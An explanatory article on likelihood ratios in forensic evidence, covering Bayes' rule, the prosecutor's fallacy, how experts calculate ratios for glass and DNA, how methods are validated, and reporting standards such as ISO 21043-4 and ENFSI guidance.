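# Likelihood ratios in forensic evidence, and why reporting them does not require courts to apply Bayes' rule

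## What is a likelihood ratio, and where does Bayes' rule come in?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one account of events over another. Forensic scientists use it to report the strength of findings such as a DNA match, glass fragments on a suspect's coat or a shoe mark on a windowsill. They calculate it by dividing the probability of the finding if the prosecution's account is true by its probability if the defence's account is true. According to the review *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), the vast majority of experts in forensic inference and statistics consider this the logically correct framework for evaluating evidence. The ratio is also one of the terms in Bayes' rule, the theorem that describes how new evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis.

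### Two hypotheses and one finding

Everything here rests on conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another thing is true. Mathematicians write the probability of A given B as P(A|B) and define it, so long as P(B) is not zero, as

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

The order of the letters in a conditional probability matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) illustrates this with a die. If the die has landed on an even number, the probability that it shows a two is 1/3. If it shows a two, the probability that the number is even is 1. Hardly anyone confuses these two probabilities for a die, but experts and judges have made that mistake with forensic evidence.

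Most writers who apply probability to trials treat a probability as a degree of belief that rests on the evidence. This is their answer to the old objection that a past event can only have a probability of 0 or 1, because the defendant either left the stain or did not. A juror does not know which is true, and a number between 0 and 1 can express how far the evidence goes towards settling the question.

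Now for an example, with invented numbers. A burglar cuts himself on a broken window and leaves a bloodstain. The laboratory finds a feature in the blood that one person in 1,000 shares, and it turns out that the defendant has this feature too. There are two hypotheses, which many forensic guidelines call "propositions":

- Hp, the prosecution hypothesis: the blood came from the defendant.
- Hd, the defence hypothesis: the blood came from someone else in the town.

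The evidence, E, is that the defendant's blood shares the feature in the stain. If Hp is true, the two were bound to agree (leaving laboratory error aside), so P(E|Hp) is 1. If Hd is true, the agreement is a coincidence, and P(E|Hd) is 1/1,000. That figure is the random-match probability: the probability that a person picked at random from the relevant population would show the same features as the trace. The relevant population is the set of people from whom the trace would have come if the defence hypothesis were true, which here means the other people in the town. So

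likelihood ratio = P(E|Hp) / P(E|Hd) = 1 / (1/1,000) = 1,000.

The finding is 1,000 times more probable if the blood came from the defendant than if it came from someone else in the town. Real cases are seldom this simple, and experts have to estimate both probabilities from databases, experiments or experience.

A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution hypothesis, and the larger it is, the stronger the support. A ratio below 1 supports the defence hypothesis. A ratio of 1/1,000 supports the defence as strongly as a ratio of 1,000 supports the prosecution. If the defendant did not have the feature, the top of the fraction would be 0 and so would the ratio, which (again leaving error aside) would rule the defendant out as the source.

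A ratio of exactly 1 means that the finding favours neither side, however rare it may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the forensic statisticians Triggs and Buckleton. In a child-abuse case, the prosecutor points out that the child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of children who have not been abused do so. If 3% of abused children also rock, the ratio is 0.03/0.03 = 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse. A small probability under the defence hypothesis means little until it is compared with the probability of the same finding under the prosecution hypothesis.

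The two hypotheses in the bloodstain example concern only where the blood came from. Hypotheses can also concern an activity ("the defendant broke the window") or the offence itself ("the defendant is guilty of burglary"), and forensic writers call this the level of issue. The ratio of 1,000 applies to the source of the blood and not to guilt, because the defendant might have cut himself there on an innocent visit the day before.

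### From prior odds to posterior odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to state in odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. If exactly one of Hp and Hd must be true and Hp has a probability of 1/11, then Hd has a probability of 10/11 and the odds on Hp are 1 to 10. Conversely, odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

From the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) equals both P(H|E) × P(E) and P(E|H) × P(H). Setting these equal for each hypothesis gives two lines:

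P(Hp|E) = P(E|Hp) × P(Hp) / P(E)

P(Hd|E) = P(E|Hd) × P(Hd) / P(E)

Divide the upper line by the lower one. P(E) cancels, which leaves the odds form of Bayes' rule:

P(Hp|E) / P(Hd|E) = [P(E|Hp) / P(E|Hd)] × [P(Hp) / P(Hd)]

**posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds**

The prior odds are the odds on the prosecution hypothesis before the fact-finder (the jury or judge who decides what happened) takes the forensic finding into account. The posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Although "prior" suggests an order in time, the prior odds rest on everything except the finding in question. If a jury hears the blood evidence on the first day and an alibi witness on the last, the alibi still belongs in the prior odds for the blood evidence.

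Suppose the same bloodstain is evidence in two trials. In one, the blood is the only evidence against the defendant. The town has 10,001 people who could have left the stain, and there is no reason to single out any of them, so the prior odds are 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives posterior odds of 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer, because about ten of the other 10,000 will have the feature by chance, making the defendant one of about eleven people who have it.

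In the other trial a neighbour saw someone like the defendant near the house that night, and the fact-finder puts the odds at 1 to 10 before considering the blood. The same multiplication gives 100 to 1, or about 99%.

| Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 10 | about 9% |
| 1 to 100 | 1,000 | 10 to 1 | about 91% |
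| 1 to 10 | 1,000 | 100 to 1 | about 99% |
| 1 to 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 | about 99.9% |

The statistician Colin Aitken gives a similar table for a ratio of 1,000 (Aitken (2018), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science*). The laboratory's finding has the same strength in every row, but the blood probably came from someone else in the top row and almost certainly came from the defendant in the bottom one. The difference comes entirely from the rest of the case, about which the laboratory usually knows little.

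### The prosecutor's fallacy

The best-known mistake with these numbers is to reverse the conditional probability, mistaking P(E|Hd) for P(Hd|E). For example, an expert testifies that if the blood came from someone else, there is a 1 in 1,000 probability of a match. A listener takes this to mean there is a 1 in 1,000 probability that the blood came from someone else, and concludes that it is 99.9% certain to be the defendant's. This mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy, or transposing the conditional.

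In the trial with no other evidence, the probability that the blood came from someone else is 10/11, or about 91%, but anyone who commits the fallacy puts it at 0.1%. In the trial with the neighbour the error is smaller, but the correct figure of about 1% is still ten times what the fallacy gives. The 0.1% figure is about right only in the bottom row of the table, where the prior odds are even and the exact probability is 1 in 1,001. Committing the fallacy therefore amounts to assuming, without noticing, that the defendant was as likely as not to be the source before anyone tested the blood.

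A likelihood ratio does not protect anyone from this. Compare two sentences:

- The finding is 1,000 times more probable if the blood came from the defendant than if it came from someone else.
- It is 1,000 times more probable that the blood came from the defendant than that it came from someone else.

The sentence about the finding correctly reports the ratio. The sentence about the blood gives posterior odds of 1,000 to 1, which nobody can get from the ratio alone. Even professionals can easily confuse the two. In *R v Deen*, an English rape case, the DNA expert put the probability of a positive test at 1 in 3 million, then gave the same figure for the probability that the DNA came from someone other than the defendant. The judge adopted the mistake and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, according to Open University teaching material.

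Defence lawyers can commit a fallacy too. In the town of 10,001 people, counsel might argue that the match is worthless because the defendant is just one of about eleven people with the feature. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is wrong, because the match has moved the odds from 1 to 10,000 up to 1 to 10. In the trial with the neighbour, the town's population is also the wrong starting point, because it leaves out what the neighbour saw.

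### A comparison, not a probability

The ratio compares two hypotheses without showing that either is probable, and both may be improbable if some other explanation is true. In the bloodstain example, the two hypotheses cover every possibility only if the blood must have come from someone in the town. If it might have come from a visitor, the ratio of 1,000 still holds between the defendant and a random townsperson, and multiplying the prior odds by it still gives the correct odds between those two. But odds of 100 to 1 no longer translate into a 99% probability that the blood is the defendant's, because there is also some probability that it is a visitor's.

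The case of Sally Clark, an English mother convicted of murdering her two baby sons and later cleared on appeal, shows the same limit. At her trial, a paediatrician put the probability of two natural cot deaths in such a family at 1 in 73 million, a figure that depends on the dubious assumption that the deaths were independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a deliberately rough estimate, on the same assumption, of 1 in 100 million for the probability that a mother would kill two babies. Two dead children are equally probable under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of killing against natural death remain 73 to 100, which slightly favours the defence. These odds do not give a probability of murder, since the boys could have died in some other way.

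### Where the idea came from

Aitken traces the use of the ratio in evidence to the Dreyfus affair. French courts martial convicted Alfred Dreyfus, an army officer, of treason in 1894 and 1899. Alphonse Bertillon, a police identification expert, had argued from coincidences in the lettering of an incriminating document that its author had forged it by a secret system. In 1904 France's highest court asked three mathematicians to examine such claims, and one of them, Henri Poincaré, wrote the report (Mansuy and Mazliak, in *Introduction au rapport de Poincaré pour le procès en cassation de Dreyfus*).

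Darboux, Appel and Poincaré (1904), in *Affaire Dreyfus*, used two urns to explain the problem. One holds 90 white balls and 10 black, the other 10 white and 90 black. Someone draws a white ball without knowing which urn it came from. The probability that it came from the mostly white urn is 9/10, but only if both urns were equally probable to begin with. If there are eleven urns and ten are mostly white, the probability is higher. (The likelihood ratio is 9 in both cases, but the posterior odds are 9 to 1 with two urns and 90 to 1 with eleven.) For a forged document, the mathematicians continued, the prior probability consists of moral considerations that no calculation can capture. They could therefore state only how many times larger a given coincidence had made the odds of forgery, not the odds themselves.

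That is the likelihood ratio in all but name, and forensic scientists still give the same reason for stopping there. But the three did not advocate the method. They complained that nobody knew how probable the coincidences would be if Bertillon's theory were true, so one of the ratio's two probabilities was missing, and they concluded that applying the calculus of probabilities to such matters was not legitimate.

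Aitken also finds the idea in the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave it its modern form for forensic science. Lindley (1977), in *Problem in Forensic Science*, worked through a burglary in which the offender breaks a window. Investigators measure the refractive index of the glass at the scene and of fragments on the suspect's clothing, and because some fragments are tiny, the measurements contain error. Lindley's answer to whether the two sets of fragments have a common source was a number by which to multiply the odds. Lund and Iyer (2016), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, note that he called it simply the factor multiplying odds. In their view, one of the framework's greatest contributions is to make clear that comparing the crime sample with the suspect's sample can never settle what the evidence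 means, and that somebody also has to ask how else the evidence could have come about.

In Lindley's scheme, as Lund and Iyer describe it, the same decision maker holds the prior odds, assesses the likelihood ratio and multiplies the two. A trial splits these tasks between people. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, want a strict split in which the expert provides the likelihood ratio and the court assigns the prior odds. In principle, the court could then multiply them to get the posterior odds. A fact-finder who states numerical prior odds and does this multiplication is formally using Bayes' rule, but few jurors would know what number to start from. Since the rule takes the ratio as an input, the question is whether a court that hears the ratio must apply the rule.

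## How does an expert arrive at a likelihood ratio?

An expert decides which question the finding can help to answer, chooses a pair of hypotheses and a relevant population, assigns a probability to the finding under each hypothesis, and divides one probability by the other. Depending on the choices made before the division, the same finding can produce a ratio of a billion or a ratio of 3.

### Which question does the finding answer?

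Both hypotheses have to concern the same level of issue. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, distinguishes four levels. In the burglary with the broken window, they might look like this:

| Level | Prosecution hypothesis | Defence hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-source | The DNA came from the defendant | The DNA came from someone else |
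| Source | The blood came from the defendant | The blood came from someone else |
| Activity | The defendant broke the window | Someone else broke the window |
| Offence | The defendant committed the burglary | Someone else committed the burglary |

Only DNA work uses the sub-source level. Laboratories can now get a DNA profile from a trace too small to identify as blood, saliva or skin. The expert can then address whose DNA it is, but not whose blood it is.

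An activity is closer to what the court wants to know, but it is harder to assess. The expert has to consider how much material the activity would transfer, how long the material would stay, and how much would be present anyway. The Regulator generally wants experts to address the activity when they have enough information.

Sometimes an expert only needs to address the source of a trace. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) describes a large fresh bloodstain at a burglar's point of entry and a suspect who says he has never been inside. If the blood is his, nobody needs expert knowledge of how blood transfers to understand what that means.

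In another of its examples, a suspect has a lot of a woman's DNA on his hands. The prosecution alleges a sexual assault, and he says the DNA came from ordinary social contact. Suppose the profile is so rare that the source-level ratio is a billion (the numbers here are invented). Both sides agree that the DNA is hers, so that ratio has no bearing on the dispute. If the expert puts the probability of finding that much DNA at 0.6 after the alleged assault and 0.2 after the social contact, the activity-level ratio is 3. A court that heard only the source-level ratio might take it as overwhelming evidence of assault.

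For this reason, ENFSI does not accept a lack of data about transfer as grounds for reporting only on the source of the trace. An examiner who does so anyway must state that the rarity of the profile does not address the alleged activity. The Forensic Science Regulator is less strict, and allows source-level reporting if the expert explains why they cannot evaluate the activity.

Experts seldom have anything to add at the level of the offence. Whether an activity was a crime often depends on consent or intent, and *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* (2022) points out that biological results cannot help with either. The review makes an exception for a burglary that involved several activities, such as breaking glass and opening a safe, where a scientist may need hypotheses about the whole offence to combine shoe marks, fibres and DNA.

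### Choosing the hypotheses and the population

ENFSI wants experts to settle the hypotheses and assign probabilities to the possible findings before they see any results. Otherwise the findings can influence the choice of hypotheses. Suppose the prosecution alleges that a man kicked in a double-glazed window, and the alternative is that he was never near it. Before the examination, the expert expects the kicker's clothes to carry many fragments from both panes. The laboratory finds two fragments, both indistinguishable from the glass in one pane but distinguishable from the glass in the other.

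ENFSI calls it misleading to ask only whether those two fragments came from that pane, because the ratio for that question leaves out all the glass that should have been on the clothes and was not. The expert has to assess the whole result, including the missing glass, against the original pair of propositions.

The defence hypothesis also determines the relevant population. In the bloodstain example, the alternative was an unknown person from the town, where one person in 1,000 had the feature. If the defendant instead blames his brother, the frequency in the town no longer matters. Brothers share many inherited features, and if the probability that this brother has the feature is 1/2, the ratio falls from 1,000 to 2. If the alternative covers both the brother and strangers, the expert also needs a weight for each. By the same reasoning, the perpetrator's ethnic origin can be relevant to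 the choice of population, but the suspect's is not.

Investigators have occasionally sampled a population for a single case. After a 1967 murder in Biggar, Scotland, a bite mark on the victim showed an unusual arrangement of teeth, which a 17-year-old suspect shared. Examiners looked at the teeth of 90 other boys of his age and found that the arrangement was not at all common. Aitken, who describes the case, notes that such sampling is rarely practical. Experts mostly rely on convenience samples, such as glass that a laboratory already holds, and he considers these acceptable if whoever collected them did so independently of the case.

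### When the defence offers no account

A suspect who answers "no comment" may leave the expert without a defence hypothesis. ENFSI allows three responses. The expert can adopt the alternative hypothesis that most reasonably reflects the suspect's position and calculate a ratio, list possible explanations without weighing them, or describe the findings and state that nobody can evaluate them without an alternative.

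The Regulator generally recommends a substitute, called a "proxy" proposition in the guidance, if the expert knows enough about the case to derive a sensible one. The expert must make clear in the report that the alternative did not come from the defendant, and must offer to revisit the evaluation if the defence supplies its own.

If the suspect gives no account, the expert can use a simple denial, that he did not do it, as the alternative. Both ENFSI and the Regulator warn that this may produce the largest possible ratio. Suppose an expert finds several glass fragments on a man's coat that match a broken window, and judges the probability of finding them to be 0.3 if he broke it. If he had nothing to do with the window, the probability might be 0.001, which gives a ratio of 300. But if he helped to sweep up the glass the next morning, the probability might be 0.1 and the ratio only 3. The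 simple denial leaves out the innocent ways the glass could have reached him, so a suspect who stays silent may face a ratio a hundred times larger than his own account would have produced. The Regulator therefore requires experts who use a simple denial to state this limitation in the report.

### Features that either match or do not

The calculation is simplest when a feature has distinct types and does not vary within one source, as with a good DNA profile from one person or the feature in the bloodstain example. When the types agree, the ratio is the inverse of the random-match probability, and ENFSI lets experts report either figure.

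Neither figure allows for a laboratory error that links the wrong person to the trace. If the probability that a mix-up would produce a false match is 1 in 10,000, the ratio for the reported match cannot be more than about 10,000, even if only one person in a billion has the profile.

### Measurements: a fragment of glass

Most forensic measurements vary, even when they come from the same object. For example, fragments of one window give slightly different readings of refractive index, which measures how strongly glass bends light. Readings from different windows vary much more. The expert needs to know both kinds of variation.

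Suppose that readings from the broken window follow a Normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1.51850 and a standard deviation of 0.00004. Suppose that readings from glass in the relevant population also follow a Normal distribution, with a mean of 1.51800 and a standard deviation of 0.00400. These values are made up but realistic. A fragment on the suspect's coat reads 1.51852.

The probability of getting exactly that reading is vanishingly small under either hypothesis, so the expert compares the heights of the two bell curves at that point. The height is a probability density, which is the probability per unit of refractive index. For a curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the density at a reading *y* is

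f(y) = [1 / (s√(2π))] × exp[−(y − m)² / (2s²)].

The reading is half a standard deviation from the window's mean, where the density is about 8,802. In the population's much wider curve, the density at the same reading is about 98.9. So

likelihood ratio = 8,802 / 98.9 ≈ 89.

The reading is about 89 times more probable if the fragment came from the window than if it came from other glass in the population. (Densities can be larger than 1. To turn them into probabilities, the expert would multiply both by the same tiny interval around the reading, and the interval cancels in the division.)

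The alternative to this calculation is a rule that declares a match if the fragment lies within two standard deviations of the window's mean. Here is how the two methods treat five possible fragments:

| Reading | Standard deviations from the window's mean | Likelihood ratio | Two-standard-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.51852 | 0.5 | 89 | match |
| 1.51857 | 1.75 | 22 | match |
| 1.51859 | 2.25 | 8 | no match |
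| 1.51862 | 3 | 1.1 | no match |
| 1.51863 | 3.25 | 0.5 | no match |

The readings 1.51857 and 1.51859 are almost the same, and both support the prosecution hypothesis, but under the rule one is a match and the other clears the suspect. Forensic statisticians call this the cliff-edge effect.

The rule also ignores differences between fragments that do match. About 1 in 63 pieces of glass in this population would fall within its limits, and an expert who followed the rule would report that figure for both the fragment at 1.51852 and the one at 1.51857, although the first provides evidence four times as strong. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, object to such rules because they create a cliff edge and waste data.

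The ratio also depends on how unusual the glass is. If the window's mean were 1.52600, far from the average, and the fragment were again half a standard deviation from that mean, the ratio would be about 660 instead of 89, because fewer other windows could have produced that reading.

This example treats the window's mean as known exactly. In practice the expert has only a few readings from the window (*x*) and a few from the coat (*y*), and does not know the true mean, θ, behind either set. Lindley's 1977 model, as Aitken presents it, averages over all the values that θ could have:

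likelihood ratio = ∫ f(x|θ) f(y|θ) f(θ) dθ / [∫ f(x|θ) f(θ) dθ × ∫ f(y|θ) f(θ) dθ].

Here f(θ) describes how the mean varies among windows in the population. The numerator has a single θ for both sets of readings, because it is calculated as if they came from one window, while the denominator has a separate θ for each set.

Such a model can become unmanageable when it includes many measurements. Experts can then reduce each comparison to one similarity score and estimate how often pairs from the same source and pairs from different sources get that score. Researchers have done this for voices and handwriting. A similarity score doesn't account for how rare the shared features are, so two items that share a common feature may get the same ratio as two that share a rare one.

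### Mixtures of DNA

A swab from a door handle may carry DNA from several people, and the laboratory sees all their genetic variants together, as peaks of different heights. Some of a person's variants may be missing, and stray ones may appear. Laboratories interpret these samples with probabilistic genotyping software such as STRmix and EuroForMix (Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024, *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*).

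In outline, the software considers each combination of genetic types that the contributors could have. It calculates how probable the observed peaks would be given that combination, and multiplies this by the probability of the combination in the population. It adds up the results assuming that the defendant is one of the contributors, does the same assuming that an unknown person contributed instead, and divides the first total by the second.

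A simplified example with one location on the DNA shows why the peak heights matter. Two people contributed to a stain that shows four variants, A, B, C and D. The defendant has C and D. Each variant makes up 10% of the copies of this location in the population, so the probability that a random person has any given pair of different variants is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02.

- If the defendant contributed, the other person must have A and B, which has a probability of 0.02.
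- If two unknown people contributed, there are six ways to share out the four variants between them, each with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The total is 0.0024.

The ratio is 0.02/0.0024, or about 8. If the peaks for A and B are tall and those for C and D are short, then A and B almost certainly came from the same person, because one person's two variants normally give peaks of similar height. Only two of the six ways remain, with a total of 0.0008, and the ratio rises to 25. Real software repeats this calculation over many locations and also models missing and stray peaks.

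### Ratios that rest on judgement

Often there is no database to consult. ENFSI asks experts to use published data where they can, then unpublished data, but also lets them draw on experience. They must still express each probability as a number between 0 and 1, not a word such as "rare". ENFSI argues that a personal probability is not arbitrary if it rests on knowledge that others can inspect. It also advises experts to try different values. For example, if an expert thinks that between 1% and 5% of shoes would leave a certain mark, and the defendant's shoe certainly would, the ratio is between 20 and 100.

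The Forensic Science Regulator says the form of the likelihood ratio should depend on the data available. With a good data set, the expert gives a number to two significant figures, or one if the number is below 10. With limited data, the expert gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred". An expert relying only on experience gives the ratio in words and says that other experts may well disagree.

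Martire, Growns and Navarro (2018) tested how good such judgements are in *What do the experts know?* They showed people 60 features of handwriting, such as a printed lower-case "z" made with two strokes, and asked what percentage of American adults write that way. The researchers had early access to a US survey that had measured these percentages, and ran the test in the two weeks before its release. Eighteen handwriting examiners who do court work and 77 people with no training took part.

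The examiners' estimates were off by 21 percentage points on average, and the novices' by 26. The American examiners were off by 20. Someone who answered 50% every time would have been off by about 25 points, so the examiners' experience had taught them something, but not much.

An error of this size can greatly distort the ratio for a rare feature. If 1% of writers have a feature and an examiner estimates 21%, the ratio falls from 100 to about 5. Underestimating the frequency of a common feature would exaggerate the evidence against the defendant.

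The average of all the examiners' estimates was off by 16.8 points, compared with 18.5 for the best individual. A statistical model that corrected for each person's habits reduced the error to 14.7, even with the novices' answers included.

The study was small and tested only one part of the ratio, examiners' estimates of frequencies. Earlier research had found examiners remarkably accurate at a different task, deciding whether two samples share a writer. But a likelihood ratio requires the frequencies, and Martire and colleagues advise caution about ratios based on experience alone.

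### Testing a method

Nobody can check the ratio in a particular case, because the right answer is unknown, but the method can be tested on many pairs of items whose true sources are known. The 2017 paper *A guideline for the validation of likelihood ratio methods* proposes a protocol for such tests at source level, with performance measures and criteria for passing. The Regulator wants similar tests for experts who rely on judgement, ideally without their knowing they are being tested. Statisticians disagree about whether the expert should put an interval around the ratio.

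A good method should give higher ratios to same-source pairs than to different-source pairs, which is called discrimination. Its ratios should also be the right size, which is called calibration. If a method is well calibrated, a ratio of 100 occurs 100 times more often among same-source pairs than among different-source pairs.

The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, covers both in one number. Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez introduced it in 2006 for software that recognises speakers, and it works for any method that produces likelihood ratios:

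Cllr = ½ × [ (1/N₁) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LRᵢ) + (1/N₂) Σ log₂(1 + LRⱼ) ].

The left-hand sum runs over the N₁ pairs that share a source, and the right-hand sum over the N₂ pairs that don't. Each pair adds a penalty. A different-source pair adds only 0.014 if its ratio is 1/100, but 1.6 if its ratio is a misleading 2, and 6.7 if it is a misleading 100. A perfect method scores 0. A method that always gives a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, scores exactly 1. A method that scores above 1 is worse than one that provides no information.

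Suppose a method gives a ratio of 100 to 90% of same-source pairs and 1/100 to the other 10%. It gives 1/100 to 90% of different-source pairs and 100 to the other 10%. Its Cllr is 0.68. A ratio of 100 is only nine times as common among same-source pairs as among different-source pairs, so the method overstates the strength of the evidence. If it had given ratios of 9 and 1/9 instead, its Cllr would have been 0.47. The difference of 0.21 is due to bad calibration. The remaining 0.47 is due to imperfect discrimination, which rescaling the ratios cannot fix.

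It is much less clear what counts as a good score between 0 and 1. To find out, Van Lierop and colleagues collected 136 publications on automated and semi-automated methods, from 2006 to 2022. Eighty reported a Cllr, including over 90% of those on speaker recognition but none of those on DNA. The reviewers suggest that the measure is less useful for clear DNA profiles, which separate people so well that the score would be close to 0 anyway. That does not explain why work on DNA mixtures also leaves it out, since they think such a measure could have a role there.

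They found no clear pattern in the values. Methods for comparing glass, paint and similar materials mostly scored below 0.4, and methods for signatures scored around 0.6. But scores varied widely within each field, and much of the variation may come from the test data. One publication on face comparison reported 0.12 on a 2011 proficiency test and 1.66 on the 2020 edition.

The measure also penalises a misleading ratio against an innocent person no more than an equally misleading ratio in favour of a guilty one, which is debatable in a criminal court. Van Lierop and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot yet tell from the published figures what a good score is, and recommend public benchmark datasets for comparing methods directly.

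## Why is the likelihood ratio recommended, and how should it be reported?

An expert who has worked out both probabilities still has to tell the court what they mean. For the burglary bloodstain, the expert could make any of five statements, and each requires different knowledge:

| What the expert says | What the expert has to know |
|---|---|
| "The blood is consistent with having come from the defendant." | That the finding is possible if the prosecution hypothesis is true |
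| "One person in 1,000 has this feature." | The probability of the finding if the defence hypothesis is true |
| "The finding is 1,000 times more probable if the blood came from the defendant than if it came from someone else in the town." | The probability of the finding under each hypothesis |
| "There is a 99.9% probability that the blood came from the defendant." | Both of those probabilities and the prior odds |
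| "The blood came from the defendant." | That the finding is impossible under every alternative |

The likelihood ratio uses both of the probabilities that a laboratory can assess, and it does not require the laboratory to know how strong the rest of the case is. Each of the other statements either omits information the laboratory has or requires information it usually lacks.

### "Consistent with"

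An expert who calls a finding "consistent with" the prosecution hypothesis does not address how probable the finding would be if that hypothesis were false. Blood with a feature that half the town shares is just as consistent with having come from the defendant as blood with a feature that one person in 1,000 shares, but the likelihood ratio is 2 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

ENFSI classes such statements as explanations, and warns that an explanation may be obvious, speculative or fanciful. Its examples, taken from the Royal Statistical Society guide *Case Assessment and Interpretation of Expert Evidence* by Jackson, Aitken and Roberts, include the statements that injuries are consistent with a blow from a claw hammer and that the defendant's shoe could have made a mark. These can help detectives look for leads, but a court cannot judge the strength of the evidence from them.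 The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts to avoid "consistent with" when a suspect has given no account, because the findings may be consistent with the alternative too.

### The rarity of the feature

The random-match probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so it is enough by itself only when the numerator is 1, as it is for a large bloodstain from one person.

In the DNA mixture from the previous section, the defendant's pair of variants occurs in 2% of people. An expert who reported only that figure would overstate the evidence by suggesting that the finding is 50 times more probable if he contributed than if he did not. The correct ratio, before taking peak heights into account, was about 8, because two strangers with other pairs of variants could also have left the same mixture.

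For some findings, there is no useful random-match probability. For example, when the dispute is about how a woman's DNA got onto a man's hands, the rarity of her profile does not help settle it.

### The probability that the defendant is the source

This is the figure a fact-finder would most like to have, but it depends on the prior odds. In the earlier table, the same laboratory finding led to probabilities from 9% to 99.9%. An expert who gives one figure has to use some value for the prior odds.

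An expert could assume the prior odds, but one who always starts from even odds will get a probability of 99.9% for the bloodstain, even in the trial where the blood is the only evidence and the correct figure is 9%.

The alternative is to assess the rest of the case, including the alibi and the eyewitness. A laboratory has no special skill at this, and the Regulator wants laboratories to keep information irrelevant to the task, such as previous convictions, away from their experts. The fact-finder might also count the same evidence twice. In the trial with the neighbour, her evidence raised the odds from 1 to 10,000 to 1 to 10, a factor of 1,000, and the blood raised them to 100 to 1. If the expert reported those final odds, and the jury then heard from the neighbour and raised them by the same factor again, it would reach 100,000 to 1.

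Experts still make such statements, especially when lawyers ask them unexpected questions. Kennedy and Champod (2026) cite a US survey of 54 participants in *Current state*, their review of how DNA scientists deal with questions about transfer. When asked how DNA had got somewhere, 53% would answer in general terms that often transposed the conditional, for example by calling one scenario more probable than another.

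### A categorical identification

An expert who states that the blood came from the defendant has to rule out every other source. The finding must therefore have probability 0 under every alternative, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. Multiplying any prior odds above 0 by an infinite ratio gives infinite posterior odds, so no alibi, however good, could count against the expert's conclusion.

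Excluding someone is much easier, because one difference is enough. An identification requires knowledge about all the sources that nobody has examined.

Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, give the example of a firearms examiner who finds that marks on a crime-scene bullet correspond to those on bullets test-fired from a suspect's gun. The examiner has observed the correspondence, but not that no other gun could leave such marks. Kotsoglou and Biedermann compare ruling out all other guns to the game *Guess Who?*, in which players can identify a face by eliminating the others because all the faces are on the board.

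The examiner might answer that in a long career they have never seen two guns leave such similar marks. Suppose they have compared the suspect's gun with 3,000 others. Even if one gun in 1,000 left marks like these, there would be a 5% chance of finding none among 3,000. Experience like this can justify a large likelihood ratio but not an infinite one.

The same applies to fingerprints. Kotsoglou and Biedermann accept that every finger's skin is unique. But a mark at a crime scene is an incomplete and distorted impression of that skin, and examiners have confused marks from different people in real cases.

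### What the international standard requires

Despite these objections, the main international standard allows categorical opinions. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21043-4, *Forensic sciences* (2025), in June 2025 after about eight years of deliberation. It covers interpretation in all forensic disciplines, whether an expert uses a statistical model or personal judgement. In its clauses, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" gives permission.

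Examiners who weigh competing hypotheses must:

- consider at least two, and specify them before the analysis;
- justify and record any later change to them;
- assess the ratio of the probabilities of the observations under each pair.

When examiners compare items, they must also consider how rare the shared properties are in the relevant population. They may not address questions framed in terms of guilt or innocence.

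ISO recommends that examiners weigh hypotheses against each other if they can formulate a relevant alternative, but they may instead look for explanations or estimate a quantity. For example, an examiner asked how fast a car was going estimates the speed, while one asked whether it broke the speed limit should compare the two possibilities. The standard therefore does not require every forensic expert to report a likelihood ratio. Its annexes on the likelihood ratio and on verbal scales are for information only, and experts may express their opinions in numbers or in words.

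The clause on categorical opinions allows them only when the examiner judges that it would be "impossible to obtain the observations if any alternative proposition were true". Kotsoglou and Biedermann agree that this is the correct logical condition. Hardly any comparison meets it, so the clause could work as a ban on identifications, but they doubt it will, because the examiner who wants to make the identification also judges whether the condition holds. They accept an identification when there are only a few possible sources and someone can examine them all. They also see a contradiction in another clause, which forbids examiners from expressing a categorical opinion as a statement of fact.

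The Regulator allows categorical opinions only for limited uses. An expert can exclude a source, or classify a material when no plausible alternative remains. For example, if a powder reacts as expected to several independent tests for a drug, and no other known substance reacts that way, the expert can name the drug. The expert must still present this as an opinion and say how uncertain it is.

ISO standards are voluntary, but the national standards bodies of 34 European countries had to adopt this one by the end of 2025. The European body that coordinates laboratory accreditation had issued its own guidance on expert opinions, and many forensic scientists considered that guidance inappropriate for their field. According to Morrison, Biedermann and colleagues (2026), in *Addendum to: A response to EA-4/23 INF:2025*, the body met several of the critics, deleted the guidance's two forensic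 examples and now refers readers to the ISO standard.

### Who else recommends the ratio

ENFSI goes further than ISO by accepting only an approach based on the likelihood ratio for evaluating the strength of findings in court, in every forensic discipline. Experts may use other statistical methods, such as a t-test, to describe their findings but not to assess their strength. ENFSI's guideline does not cover categorical identifications of fingerprints, handwriting or firearms, but ENFSI still wants the examiners who make them to be able to justify the underlying likelihood ratio.

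According to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025), the Royal Statistical Society also recommends likelihood ratios. In *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting*, which covers work on human remains, the board of Europe's forensic anthropology society refers readers to the ISO standard and to likelihood ratios.

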